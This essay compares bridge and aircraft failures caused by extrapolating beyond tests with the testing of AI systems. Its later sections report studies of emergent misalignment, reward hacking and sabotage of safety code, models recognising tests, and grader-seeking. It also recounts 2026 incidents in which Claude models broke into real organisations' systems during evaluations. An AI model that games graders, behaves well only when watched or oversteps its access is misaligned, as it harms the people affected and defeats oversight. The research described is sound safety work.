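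### A thirty-year cycle

The five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker, who considered the first four bridges and 1970, offered the timing only as "a point for discussion", but Petroski based a forecast on it.

Such even gaps would be surprising if someone had fixed the list of bridges in advance. With 1847 and 1970 as end points and three other dates scattered at random between them, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is

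(1 − 4 × 28/123)³

or about 1 in 1,400. But someone with 20 notable failures to choose from can pick three of them in 1,140 ways. On average, about 0.8 of those combinations would be this evenly spaced by luck alone.

Sibly chose the bridges for the history of their designs and probably not for their dates, but the list leaves out bridges that fit the theory better than the Tay does. The King Street Bridge in Melbourne cracked in 1962 because its builders used a high-strength steel that was new to Australia and did not realise how easily welding could make it brittle. The Point Pleasant Bridge over the Ohio River fell in 1967, killing 46 people, because of a kind of corrosion cracking. Engineers in the 1920s did not know that this cracking could affect the bridge's steel in rural air. Including these two bridges splits the last 30-year gap into gaps of 22, 5 and 3 years.

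Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. If so, each type of bridge should fail about thirty years after engineers pioneered it. The trussed cast-iron girder lasted 16 years before the Dee collapse, and the Quebec Bridge fell 17 years after the Forth Bridge opened. Only the deflection theory fits, since engineers first used it on the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, 31 years before Tacoma Narrows fell. Quebec's consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had not forgotten the Forth Bridge either. He had scathingly criticised it in 1890 for being too cautious, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*.

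### What happened to the forecasts

In 1993 Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported at the time. In a cable-stayed bridge, straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. Engineers originally intended the design for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and the cables often vibrated unexpectedly in wind and rain.

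No such bridge fell, but in 2004 Petroski argued that two footbridges had fulfilled the forecast. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999 because it swayed, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000. Nobody died and neither bridge collapsed, but the footbridges illustrate Sibly and Walker's mechanism better than most of the original four examples. Pedestrians push slightly sideways at half the rate of their footsteps, and designers had always ignored this force. On these bridges, its frequency was close to one of the bridge's natural frequencies. Once the deck began to sway, people fell into step with it to keep their balance and made it sway more. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat but missed the problem.

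After an interstate highway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in August 2007, Petroski told Grayson (2007, *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*) that the year "might still be in the range". A range of seven years either way covers 15 years in every 30, so half of all failures would fall within it by chance. Petroski later excluded Minneapolis because undersized connecting plates had caused the collapse. A cable-stayed bridge did collapse in Genoa in 2018, killing 43 people, but it was about 50 years old and its stays had corroded.

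Petroski could reply that engineers prevented the predicted collapse. On China's Dongting Lake Bridge, some cables swung by as much as 4 feet until engineers fitted dampers to all of them. Blockley argues that a forecast of failure can make people more careful, which then makes the forecast wrong. That may be true, but then neither a collapse nor the absence of one would be evidence against the cycle. Petroski predicts the next collapse for about 2030, and again considers cable-stayed bridges the most likely to fail.

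### Extrapolations that worked

Sibly and Walker began with collapses, so their cases cannot show how often extrapolation leads to one. Since 1903, ten suspension bridges have held the record for the longest suspended span, and none has fallen. Tacoma Narrows never held the record. The largest proportional increase in the record came with the George Washington Bridge, from 1,850 feet to 3,500.

Ten successes could still owe a lot to luck. If each bridge had had a one-in-four chance of collapsing, all ten would have survived about one time in 18. A list of record spans also leaves out slenderness, and Tacoma was the most extreme case. The George Washington Bridge's success had encouraged Tacoma's reviewers to accept its slenderness.

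Similarly, the Boeing 707, Douglas DC-8 and French Caravelle jet airliners all entered service in 1958 or 1959, and none suffered a series of cabin failures like the Comet's. The redesigned Comet 4 flew with airlines from 1958 to 1980. But these aircraft are weak evidence that extrapolation is usually safe, because their designers had the results of the Comet investigation.

### What the successes had in common

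Several successful designs had large margins. The Forth Bridge was an unfamiliar type when John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, but they made it massive because the Tay Bridge had just collapsed. The George Washington Bridge's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, according to Brady, more than five times as much as Tacoma's. A margin can protect against an effect that nobody has thought of, but only if it is in the relevant property. The Comet's cabin had plenty of spare strength but very little spare fatigue life.

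Independent checks seem to help when the checkers have time and are willing to disagree. At Quebec, Cooper had no staff and never visited the site while the superstructure was going up. Others trusted the design because of his reputation, much as Tacoma's reviewers trusted Moisseiff. For the replacement bridge, a board of engineers had the calculations checked and rechecked and tested its assumptions by experiment. Even then, a casting broke in 1916 as workers lifted the central span, which fell into the river. Workers completed a new span in 1917, and the government accepted the bridge in August 1918.

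Extending a design in small steps makes it safer only if someone measures the effect that grows with each step. The Dee Bridge collapsed after 16 years of similar bridges, and the Quebec Bridge collapsed with a span only slightly longer than the Forth's, while the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span in one step and survived. Petroski told Grayson that failures tend to happen to structures that engineers consider standard, because engineers take more care over something really new.

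Engineers also have to act on anomalies. Thomas Telford dealt with the wind vibrations that appeared when his Menai Bridge opened in 1826. Steinman used simple fixes to reduce, but not eliminate, the sway of two of his own bridges, according to Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn't Collapse*. At Quebec, inspectors reported bent compression members for weeks while work continued. Cooper finally sent the bridge company a telegram, which arrived at 1:15 p.m., but the bridge fell at about 5:30 and killed 75 men, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. Tacoma's engineers studied the bridge's motion for months but kept it open until the morning it collapsed.

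All this comes from comparing a few famous structures. Many successful bridges may also have had thin margins and careless reviewers, but nobody has counted them.

### Tacoma and the Comet compared

| | Tacoma Narrows | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Variable extrapolated | Shallowness and narrowness for the span, with a light deck | Cabin pressure and altitude, with a thin skin |
| Neglected effect | Air forces that change with the deck's own motion | Peak stress at small details under repeated pressure |
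| Theory available | Flutter of thin wings; self-excited motion of blunt shapes | Principles of fatigue, but no law of crack growth |
| Test performed | None in wind before construction | Static test to 2P; 18,000 pressure cycles on a section that earlier tests had overloaded |
| Warning seen | Visible vertical motion from May 1940 | None that anyone recognised before the Elba accident |
| Time for response | Six months from first motion to collapse | None before Elba; 88 days from Elba to Naples |

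Tacoma's long warning was less clear than it looks in the table, because the deck moved only up and down until its last hour.

With a fleet, engineers can learn from the first failure in time to prevent another. The loss near Elba was a warning about every other Comet. If BOAC had kept the type on the ground until someone had tested a complete cabin, the 21 people on the Naples flight would have lived. The engineers at Tacoma had only the bridge's movement to learn from, because the first failure destroyed the only example.

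### Are such failures a price of progress?

Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge and served on the federal board that investigated the Tacoma Narrows collapse, thought that some failures were unavoidable. When a structure is much larger than earlier ones, he wrote, engineers have to rely largely on judgement, and if failures result, "we must accept them as a price for human progress" (quoted in STRUCTURE magazine). Petroski (American Institute of Steel Construction, 2006) cites Alfred Pugsley's related argument that if no structure ever failed, engineers would be too cautious and would waste money that society could better spend elsewhere.

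The costs at Tacoma partly support this argument. Moisseiff's design was about $4 million cheaper than Eldridge's. On money alone, that saving justifies building a $7 million bridge if the chance of losing it is below 57 per cent. But that calculation leaves out the people on the bridge and the ten years before a replacement opened.

Ammann's own board also undermines his claim that neither theory nor experience was an adequate guide. It noted that wind had already destroyed lighter and shorter suspension bridges. According to NASA (2013), John Roebling had studied those failures in the nineteenth century and used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and steadying cables to prevent more. The board had "no doubt" that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and expected further research to make such bridges cheaper. By that account, Tacoma's designers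 could have built a safe bridge with the knowledge of 1938, but it would have cost more.

Ammann's "we" is also too broad. Engineers learned from these failures, but the 75 workers killed at Quebec and the 56 people killed on the two Comets had not agreed to the risk. A wind-tunnel test on a short section of Tacoma's deck could have provided some of the same knowledge without a collapse.

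## Are AI systems being used beyond what their tests cover?

Companies now give AI systems longer and more varied work than any test can reproduce, so they too have to extrapolate from test results. Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training first adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Later training, often by reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that score highly with a grader, usually another program. Developers and outside groups then run evaluations, in which they give the model set tasks or situations and score what it does.

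People extrapolate three things from a model's results. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Task performance is what it can do, such as fixing a program. Behaviour is what it tends to do, such as telling the truth when a lie would score better. Forecasts of loss have the best record, and forecasts of behaviour have the worst.

### Training loss

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the errors of several kinds of neural network fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar curves for language models in 2020, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted their loss with

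L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Hoffmann's group obtained 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28, with E at 1.69.

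DeepMind had built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.993. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same computing, but its loss should be 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937. DeepMind built that model too and called it Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

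Kaplan's group had equally smooth curves, but advised spending most of any extra computing on larger models. Hoffmann's group later found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how the small test models had been trained. The constants are also less certain than they look. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got 1.82 for E.

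The loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, has still been predictable. OpenAI accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computation.

But loss is an average over every kind of text. Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability of 14.4 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for Gopher, and that difference doesn't show what the model has learned to do. When a task has many steps, a gradual improvement in each step can also look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent of attempts.

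Results from smaller AI models don't always predict how a larger one will perform. OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on a task that tested whether a model could judge a bet by its odds rather than its result, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss is an even weaker guide to a model's behaviour. A developer can train one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive, and end up with two models that predict ordinary text about equally well.

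### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures task performance by time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on each task and fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

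p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and s is how sharply success falls with length.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

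The original paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that rate for 20 months from March 2025 gives a horizon of 7 hours, about a quarter of what models reached. Anyone who relied on the trend would have correctly expected much longer tasks, but not so soon. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which gives 25 hours over the same 20 months. That is close to what models reached, though some of the growth had already happened when METR made the estimate.

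A model with a horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily be left alone for a day. If s is 1, which is close to the slope for the best model of early 2025, the model would complete a three-hour task 90 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent reliability, the task could be no longer than 16 minutes.

Real work seems to be harder than the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. That ratio is uncertain because Naam had to convert other benchmark scores into METR's units, and some tasks that employees hand over may be impossible. The gap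 between 90 and 46 per cent is harder to dismiss, although it compares different models on different work.

METR's tasks favour work that a program can check. Kinniment's team therefore added tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier.

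The measurements become less certain as fewer tasks remain that models fail. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the curve without changing its slope. The doubling time could change more if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

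METR (2026) states that its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a narrow change in training could alter a model's behaviour broadly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including praise for Nazi leaders and claims that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

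In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a class on security. The model's other answers stayed normal. The apparent intention behind the code therefore affected how the model behaved outside coding, and no test of coding skill would have detected that.

Later work in 2025 found the effect in other settings. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, in models as small as half a billion parameters. An OpenAI group led by Miles Wang linked it to a pattern inside the model that resembles a villainous character, and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it could arise from reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, for instance by tampering with the tests for its code. They gave a model documents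 about such cheats, then trained it on real coding exercises where these cheats were possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged code for AI safety research in 12 per cent of trials. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks.

*Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, reports that common remedies can hide the behaviour behind triggers, so that a model passes the usual questions but still misbehaves in contexts that resemble its bad training.

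The first result came with little warning, and no trend pointed to it. Owain Evans, who led Betley's group, said that researchers who rated a list of possible outcomes beforehand found the real ones highly surprising. The group found the result by testing, but only because it asked questions far from the subject of the training. The finding has since supported a successful extrapolation. In 2026 Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a cyberattack by AI agents and ran nine models in it. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, and the eight ordinary models never did.

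### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation of behaviour is informative only if the model would act the same way outside it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to identify the evaluations. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people scored 92 per cent.

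Suppose a model would break a rule in 5 per cent of real cases, but it detects nine in ten tests and follows the rule in those. The measured rate would then be 0.5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but bring the estimate no closer to 5 per cent.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But after training, the model also mentioned being tested more often in its written reasoning. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that the model took fewer covert actions when it was aware of being tested and more when it was not. Some of the improvement was therefore real and some probably occurred because the model recognised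 the tests, but nobody could say exactly how much.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned of this on theoretical grounds, describing deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and evaluation because it is being watched. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that larger open models distinguish tests from real use more clearly in their internal activity, and that the change with size follows a regular curve. Schoen's group could not have used either source to correct the 0.4 per cent figure.

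### Reward-seeking

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that graders prefer double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

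gap = R₁ − R₂

where R₁ is how often the first copy uses double marks and R₂ how often the second does. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the user. Teaching the preference through documents avoids a problem with simply stating it in the prompt, which models sometimes recognised as a trap.

They applied this to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of o3, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each stage, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The evidence for the increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other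 two.

The team then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job.

| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who saw only the 9 per cent would have thought the late version the more honest of the two.

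The method also passed a check on models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to reward hack. In one, the average gap rose to 86 points, from 33 in the unmodified model. In a second, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, it rose from 2 to 15. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The method also needed so much adjustment that a gap of zero in a new model would be hard to interpret. The figures do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

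In this case, theory came first. Several writers, including Hubinger's group in 2019 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023, had argued that training could favour a model that pursues reward for its own sake or for some further purpose. They did not say how often or when this would happen, and ordinary tests could not have shown it, because the two kinds of model pass the same tests.

### The test incidents of 2026

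On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, added a fourth case. An outside company had built all the exercises. Their prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the testers believed this too, but a configuration error had left the connection open. De Havilland's engineers also misjudged what their test represented when they relied on results from a fuselage that earlier tests had altered.

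Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated, but it withdrew that account after studying them more closely. Investigators reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points and with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond the exercise. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

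Checks before release had found milder forms of both faults, but nothing that suggested faults this severe. None of the checks had given a model a task with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether the situation was simulated. Anthropic has since built a test that does, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to estimate rates in real use from these results, because the auditing program was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that called the test a simulation was correct.

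Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it, one with exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is legitimately blocked and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, which might have served as a warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

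## Do the two disasters show that AI alignment needs theory first?

Some AI safety researchers think people should understand how advanced AI systems work before building them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable AI will operate in conditions that no test has covered.
2. New kinds of failure may appear in those conditions.
3. The first such failure may be one that nobody can undo.
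4. People therefore need to understand these systems before they build them, because they can't count on learning from the failure.

The Tacoma and Comet failures look like natural examples, but the best-known versions of the argument use other comparisons.

### Who makes the argument

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out one of the fullest versions of the argument that alignment needs theory first in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He compares testing an AI before release to making Bob the mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still remove him, but that is a poor guide to what he will do with an army. Similarly, an AI that could really seize power would be in a situation that no laboratory had reproduced. On this view, only a theory of how the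 AI thinks could connect its behaviour in tests to its behaviour in that situation.

Soares's other example comes from physics. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions for two centuries, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. It leaves out a factor of

1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the object and c the speed of light. At the Earth's speed around the Sun, this factor differs from 1 by five parts in a billion. At nine-tenths of the speed of light it is 2.3. The footbridge formula went wrong in the same way, when an effect too small to notice grew until it mattered more than anything the formula included.

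But Newton's mechanics was itself a very good theory. Soares accepts the implication that even a successful theory of AI minds might fail on the "first critical try". Soares also expects research into how AI works to make AI more powerful before making it safer, and doubts that regulators could tell real solutions from fake ones. The post therefore recommends stopping altogether, with "make AI a science again" as the fallback.

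Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, has also argued that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He earlier compared the problem to aiming a rocket at the Moon without knowing the laws of motion. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book draws on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, argues more narrowly that experiments are necessary but that people need theory to know what they can safely infer from them. The people who brought bridges and aircraft into the debate mostly disagreed.

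### What the Wright brothers knew

In a comment on Soares's post, jdp argues that the Wright brothers, whom people have cited as a model of solving control before increasing power, did nearly the opposite. In jdp's account, they started from the published aerodynamic data, found much of it wrong and made their own measurements. They solved steering only once they had a glider good enough to learn from.

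The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* gives a similar history but draws a different lesson. The Wright brothers thought control was the main problem and spent years on gliders before adding a motor. They flew the gliders like kites from the ground, stayed low when they were on board, and practised over soft sand. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, put power first, and his aircraft crashed into the Potomac. Even so, Orville Wright later crashed during a demonstration and killed his passenger. The essay does not claim that the same pattern would work for AI.

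In both accounts, the theory of the time was often wrong, which counts against putting theory before experiment. But the Wrights learned most of what they needed without risking a powered aircraft, by flying kites, watching birds and building a wind tunnel, so they are a good example of gaining understanding before adding power. In arguments about the fourth step, one side often uses "understand" to mean having a mathematical theory, while the other uses it to mean having any reliable knowledge, including test results.

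A defender of Soares replied that the Wrights understood flight far better than anyone understands a language model, and compared today's machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* has evidence for both sides. It reports that mathematically principled designs now bring only marginal gains, while larger models trained on more data show remarkable abilities that existing theory did not predict. Developers can evidently make progress without a theory, but they don't know in advance what abilities their models will have.

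### Would a proof have saved the bridge?

Kosoy debated this with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, while discussing how to define alignment. Shah said that a designer who had never thought of resonance might prove that a bridge could withstand wind and traffic, and the bridge could still collapse. For complicated real systems, he argued, people either can't prove anything or have to use unrealistic assumptions.

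Kosoy answered that the designer doesn't need to think of resonance, because it follows from the equations for any oscillator. A proof that covered all outside forces within a certain range of sizes and frequencies would cover resonance too, as long as those limits were realistic.

The actual cause of the Tacoma collapse supports Shah's argument better than resonance would. The force that destroyed the bridge depended on the deck's own motion, so it was not simply an outside force. A proof of the kind Kosoy described could have been mathematically correct and still have led engineers to approve the bridge. Moisseiff's calculations had the same weakness, since they treated the wind as a steady sideways push.

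Kosoy has a good reply: a proof forces people to state their assumptions, and they can then check each one. If the reviewers of 1938 had had to sign a statement that the force of the wind did not depend on the deck's motion, one of them might have asked how anybody knew, and a wind-tunnel test could have settled it. The theory would then have been useful mainly for showing which experiment to do.

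Commenters on an essay by Paul Christiano, who was then working on alignment theory, also argued about bridges. One said that most possible bridge designs would fall down at once, yet anyone could win money by betting that a newly finished bridge will stand. Another replied that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI. Both points are fair. The number of possible bad designs is a poor guide to what engineers will build, but bridge engineers became reliable partly because so many earlier bridges fell.

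### Christiano's worst-case method

Christiano's 2021 essay describes a kind of theoretical work that doesn't require a complete science of minds. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI deceives its developers and resists correction. If he finds one, however unlikely, he rejects or changes the method.

Suppose developers show people predicted video of the results of different plans, and train an AI to choose the plans people prefer. If the AI understands the world better than those people do, it could find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows pleasant fake footage, which people would rate more highly than any real outcome. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but thought it plausible enough to rule out the method.

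BOAC's committee did something similar when it listed possible causes of the Elba accident. Under Christiano's rule, it would have had to show that cabin fatigue couldn't happen instead of setting it aside as unlikely. That would have kept the Comet on the ground until someone tested a complete cabin. Following the rule is expensive, though, and it still depends on somebody thinking of how the failure could happen.

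Christiano recommends doing theoretical and practical work at the same time, and expects the practical work to cost far more in the end. He gives a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that survives every story, and about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work will matter.

### How well the cases support each premise

The first premise holds without the bridge and aircraft cases, because developers already give AI systems work that their tests don't cover. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 happened in such conditions.

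Tacoma and the Comet support the second premise by showing that such failures can happen, but, like Sibly and Walker's list of collapses, they can't show how often. The broad misbehaviour that followed training language models on insecure code is more direct evidence for the premise. The Comet also shows that a surprising failure needn't involve unknown science, because de Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue but misjudged a test.

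Neither case supports the third premise. Both failures were local, so engineers could study them and change later designs. The AI incidents of 2026 were also local, and Anthropic learned from them. An AI could probably cause a failure that nobody could undo only by doing harm on an enormous scale or by stopping people from correcting it. Any evidence for this premise has to come from AI, because bridges and aircraft can't stop people from repairing them.

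AI also differs from aircraft in how easily people can study it. A model that detects a test may behave differently in it, whereas a cabin cracks in a water tank much as it does in flight under the same loads. But developers can copy a model exactly and run it through the same situation thousands of times, which no aircraft maker can do with a cabin. Faults that don't depend on whether the model detects a test should therefore be easier to investigate in AI than in aircraft.

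The history of both fields counts against the strongest form of the conclusion. Paris's law appeared in 1961 and Scanlan and Tomko's flutter derivatives in 1971. If engineers had waited for them, there would have been no Boeing 707 in 1958 and no second Tacoma bridge in 1950. Waiting might not have produced the theories either, since both rely on measurements from cracked metal sheets and wind tunnels. But by the 1950s engineers knew which dangers to guard against because a bridge had fallen and aircraft had crashed, so their success gives little guidance for a case in which the first failure must not happen.

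### What could play the part of fracture mechanics?

Paris's law takes something an engineer can measure now, the length of a crack, and predicts how it will grow. The closest equivalents for AI borrow their mathematics from evolutionary biology. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The share of attempts that show a particular behaviour, such as flattering the user, then changes at a rate of

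dπ/dt = cπA

- π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour.
- A is how far those attempts score above the average for all attempts.
- c is a constant for how strongly each batch of training changes the model.
- t is the number of batches.

Suppose the odds of the behaviour grow by about 5 per cent with each batch. A behaviour that starts in 1 attempt in 100 reaches half of all attempts after about 92 batches, and one that starts in 1 attempt in 10,000 takes only twice as long, about 184. But developers who ran 1,000 tests before training would have had a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the rarer behaviour.

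*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related formula, the Price equation, to show that a trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it occurs more often in attempts that score well for other reasons. A trait that never occurs can't spread. Because π appears on the right-hand side, behaviours that are already common also have an advantage, which is one reason for the "rich-get-richer" dynamics in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

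Some evidence suggests that this kind of equation works on real models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fitted the constant to one training run, then compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs. It predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from a behaviour's starting share and score together than from the starting share alone. Scanlan similarly took the form of his equation for bridges from theory and the numbers from measurement.

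The weakness is that somebody has to name and measure the behaviour first. The equation also wouldn't have predicted the insecure-code result, which came from training on fixed examples rather than reinforcement learning.

On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why traits spread in this kind of training. It makes the testable prediction that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If developers divide training equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works in only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice that a general strategy gets.

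*Physics of RL* describes a simpler model with the same prediction and also estimates how variety and rarity trade off. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start. Each time its starting probability falls tenfold, variety must increase by roughly the same factor to compensate.

Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader in later stages of training. This fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because they followed a single training run. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and compare them. Even if the prediction held, it would not show what a reward-seeking model would do once it had real power.

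A pattern is less useful as a warning when no one can explain it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, across 13 models and 10 training methods, part of the change in a model's parameters follows a straight line during training. Researchers can predict the final update from the early part of a run and keep more than 96 per cent of the model's reasoning performance. But without an explanation, they have no reason to expect the line to stay straight under a new kind of training.

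### A proof about mistakes that nobody can undo

Kosoy's approach starts with an idealised agent. Kosoy wants to define a way for an AI to learn from a user and to prove, under stated assumptions about the world, that the AI's regret stays small when judged by the user's own beliefs. In learning theory, regret is the reward an agent loses because it has to learn about its surroundings instead of knowing them from the start.

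Suppose an agent faces two identical doors. One leads to a steady reward and the other destroys the agent. If the agent opens a door, it has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed, and if it never opens one, it gains nothing. It can't learn which door is safe by trial and error, because it wouldn't survive a wrong choice. As Shah pointed out to Kosoy, a proof of safety therefore has to assume that the agent or the user already knows about such traps.

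This result is the closest thing to a mathematical version of the theory-first argument, and it correctly shows that an agent can't rely on trial and error alone where mistakes are permanent. But it doesn't establish how many traps the real world contains, or that the missing knowledge must be a theory, since a warning from someone who had looked behind the doors would also be enough.

So far this work has produced conditions for safety, but no forecasts of what a particular language model will do. Kosoy conceded in the exchange with Shah that the strongest results covered only fairly simple learning systems. Those results could also be correct for an idealized system and wrong for a real one, just as Theodorsen's flutter equations were correct for an ideal wing but gave the wrong sign for the damping of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's twisting motion.

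### Margins, stages and independent checks

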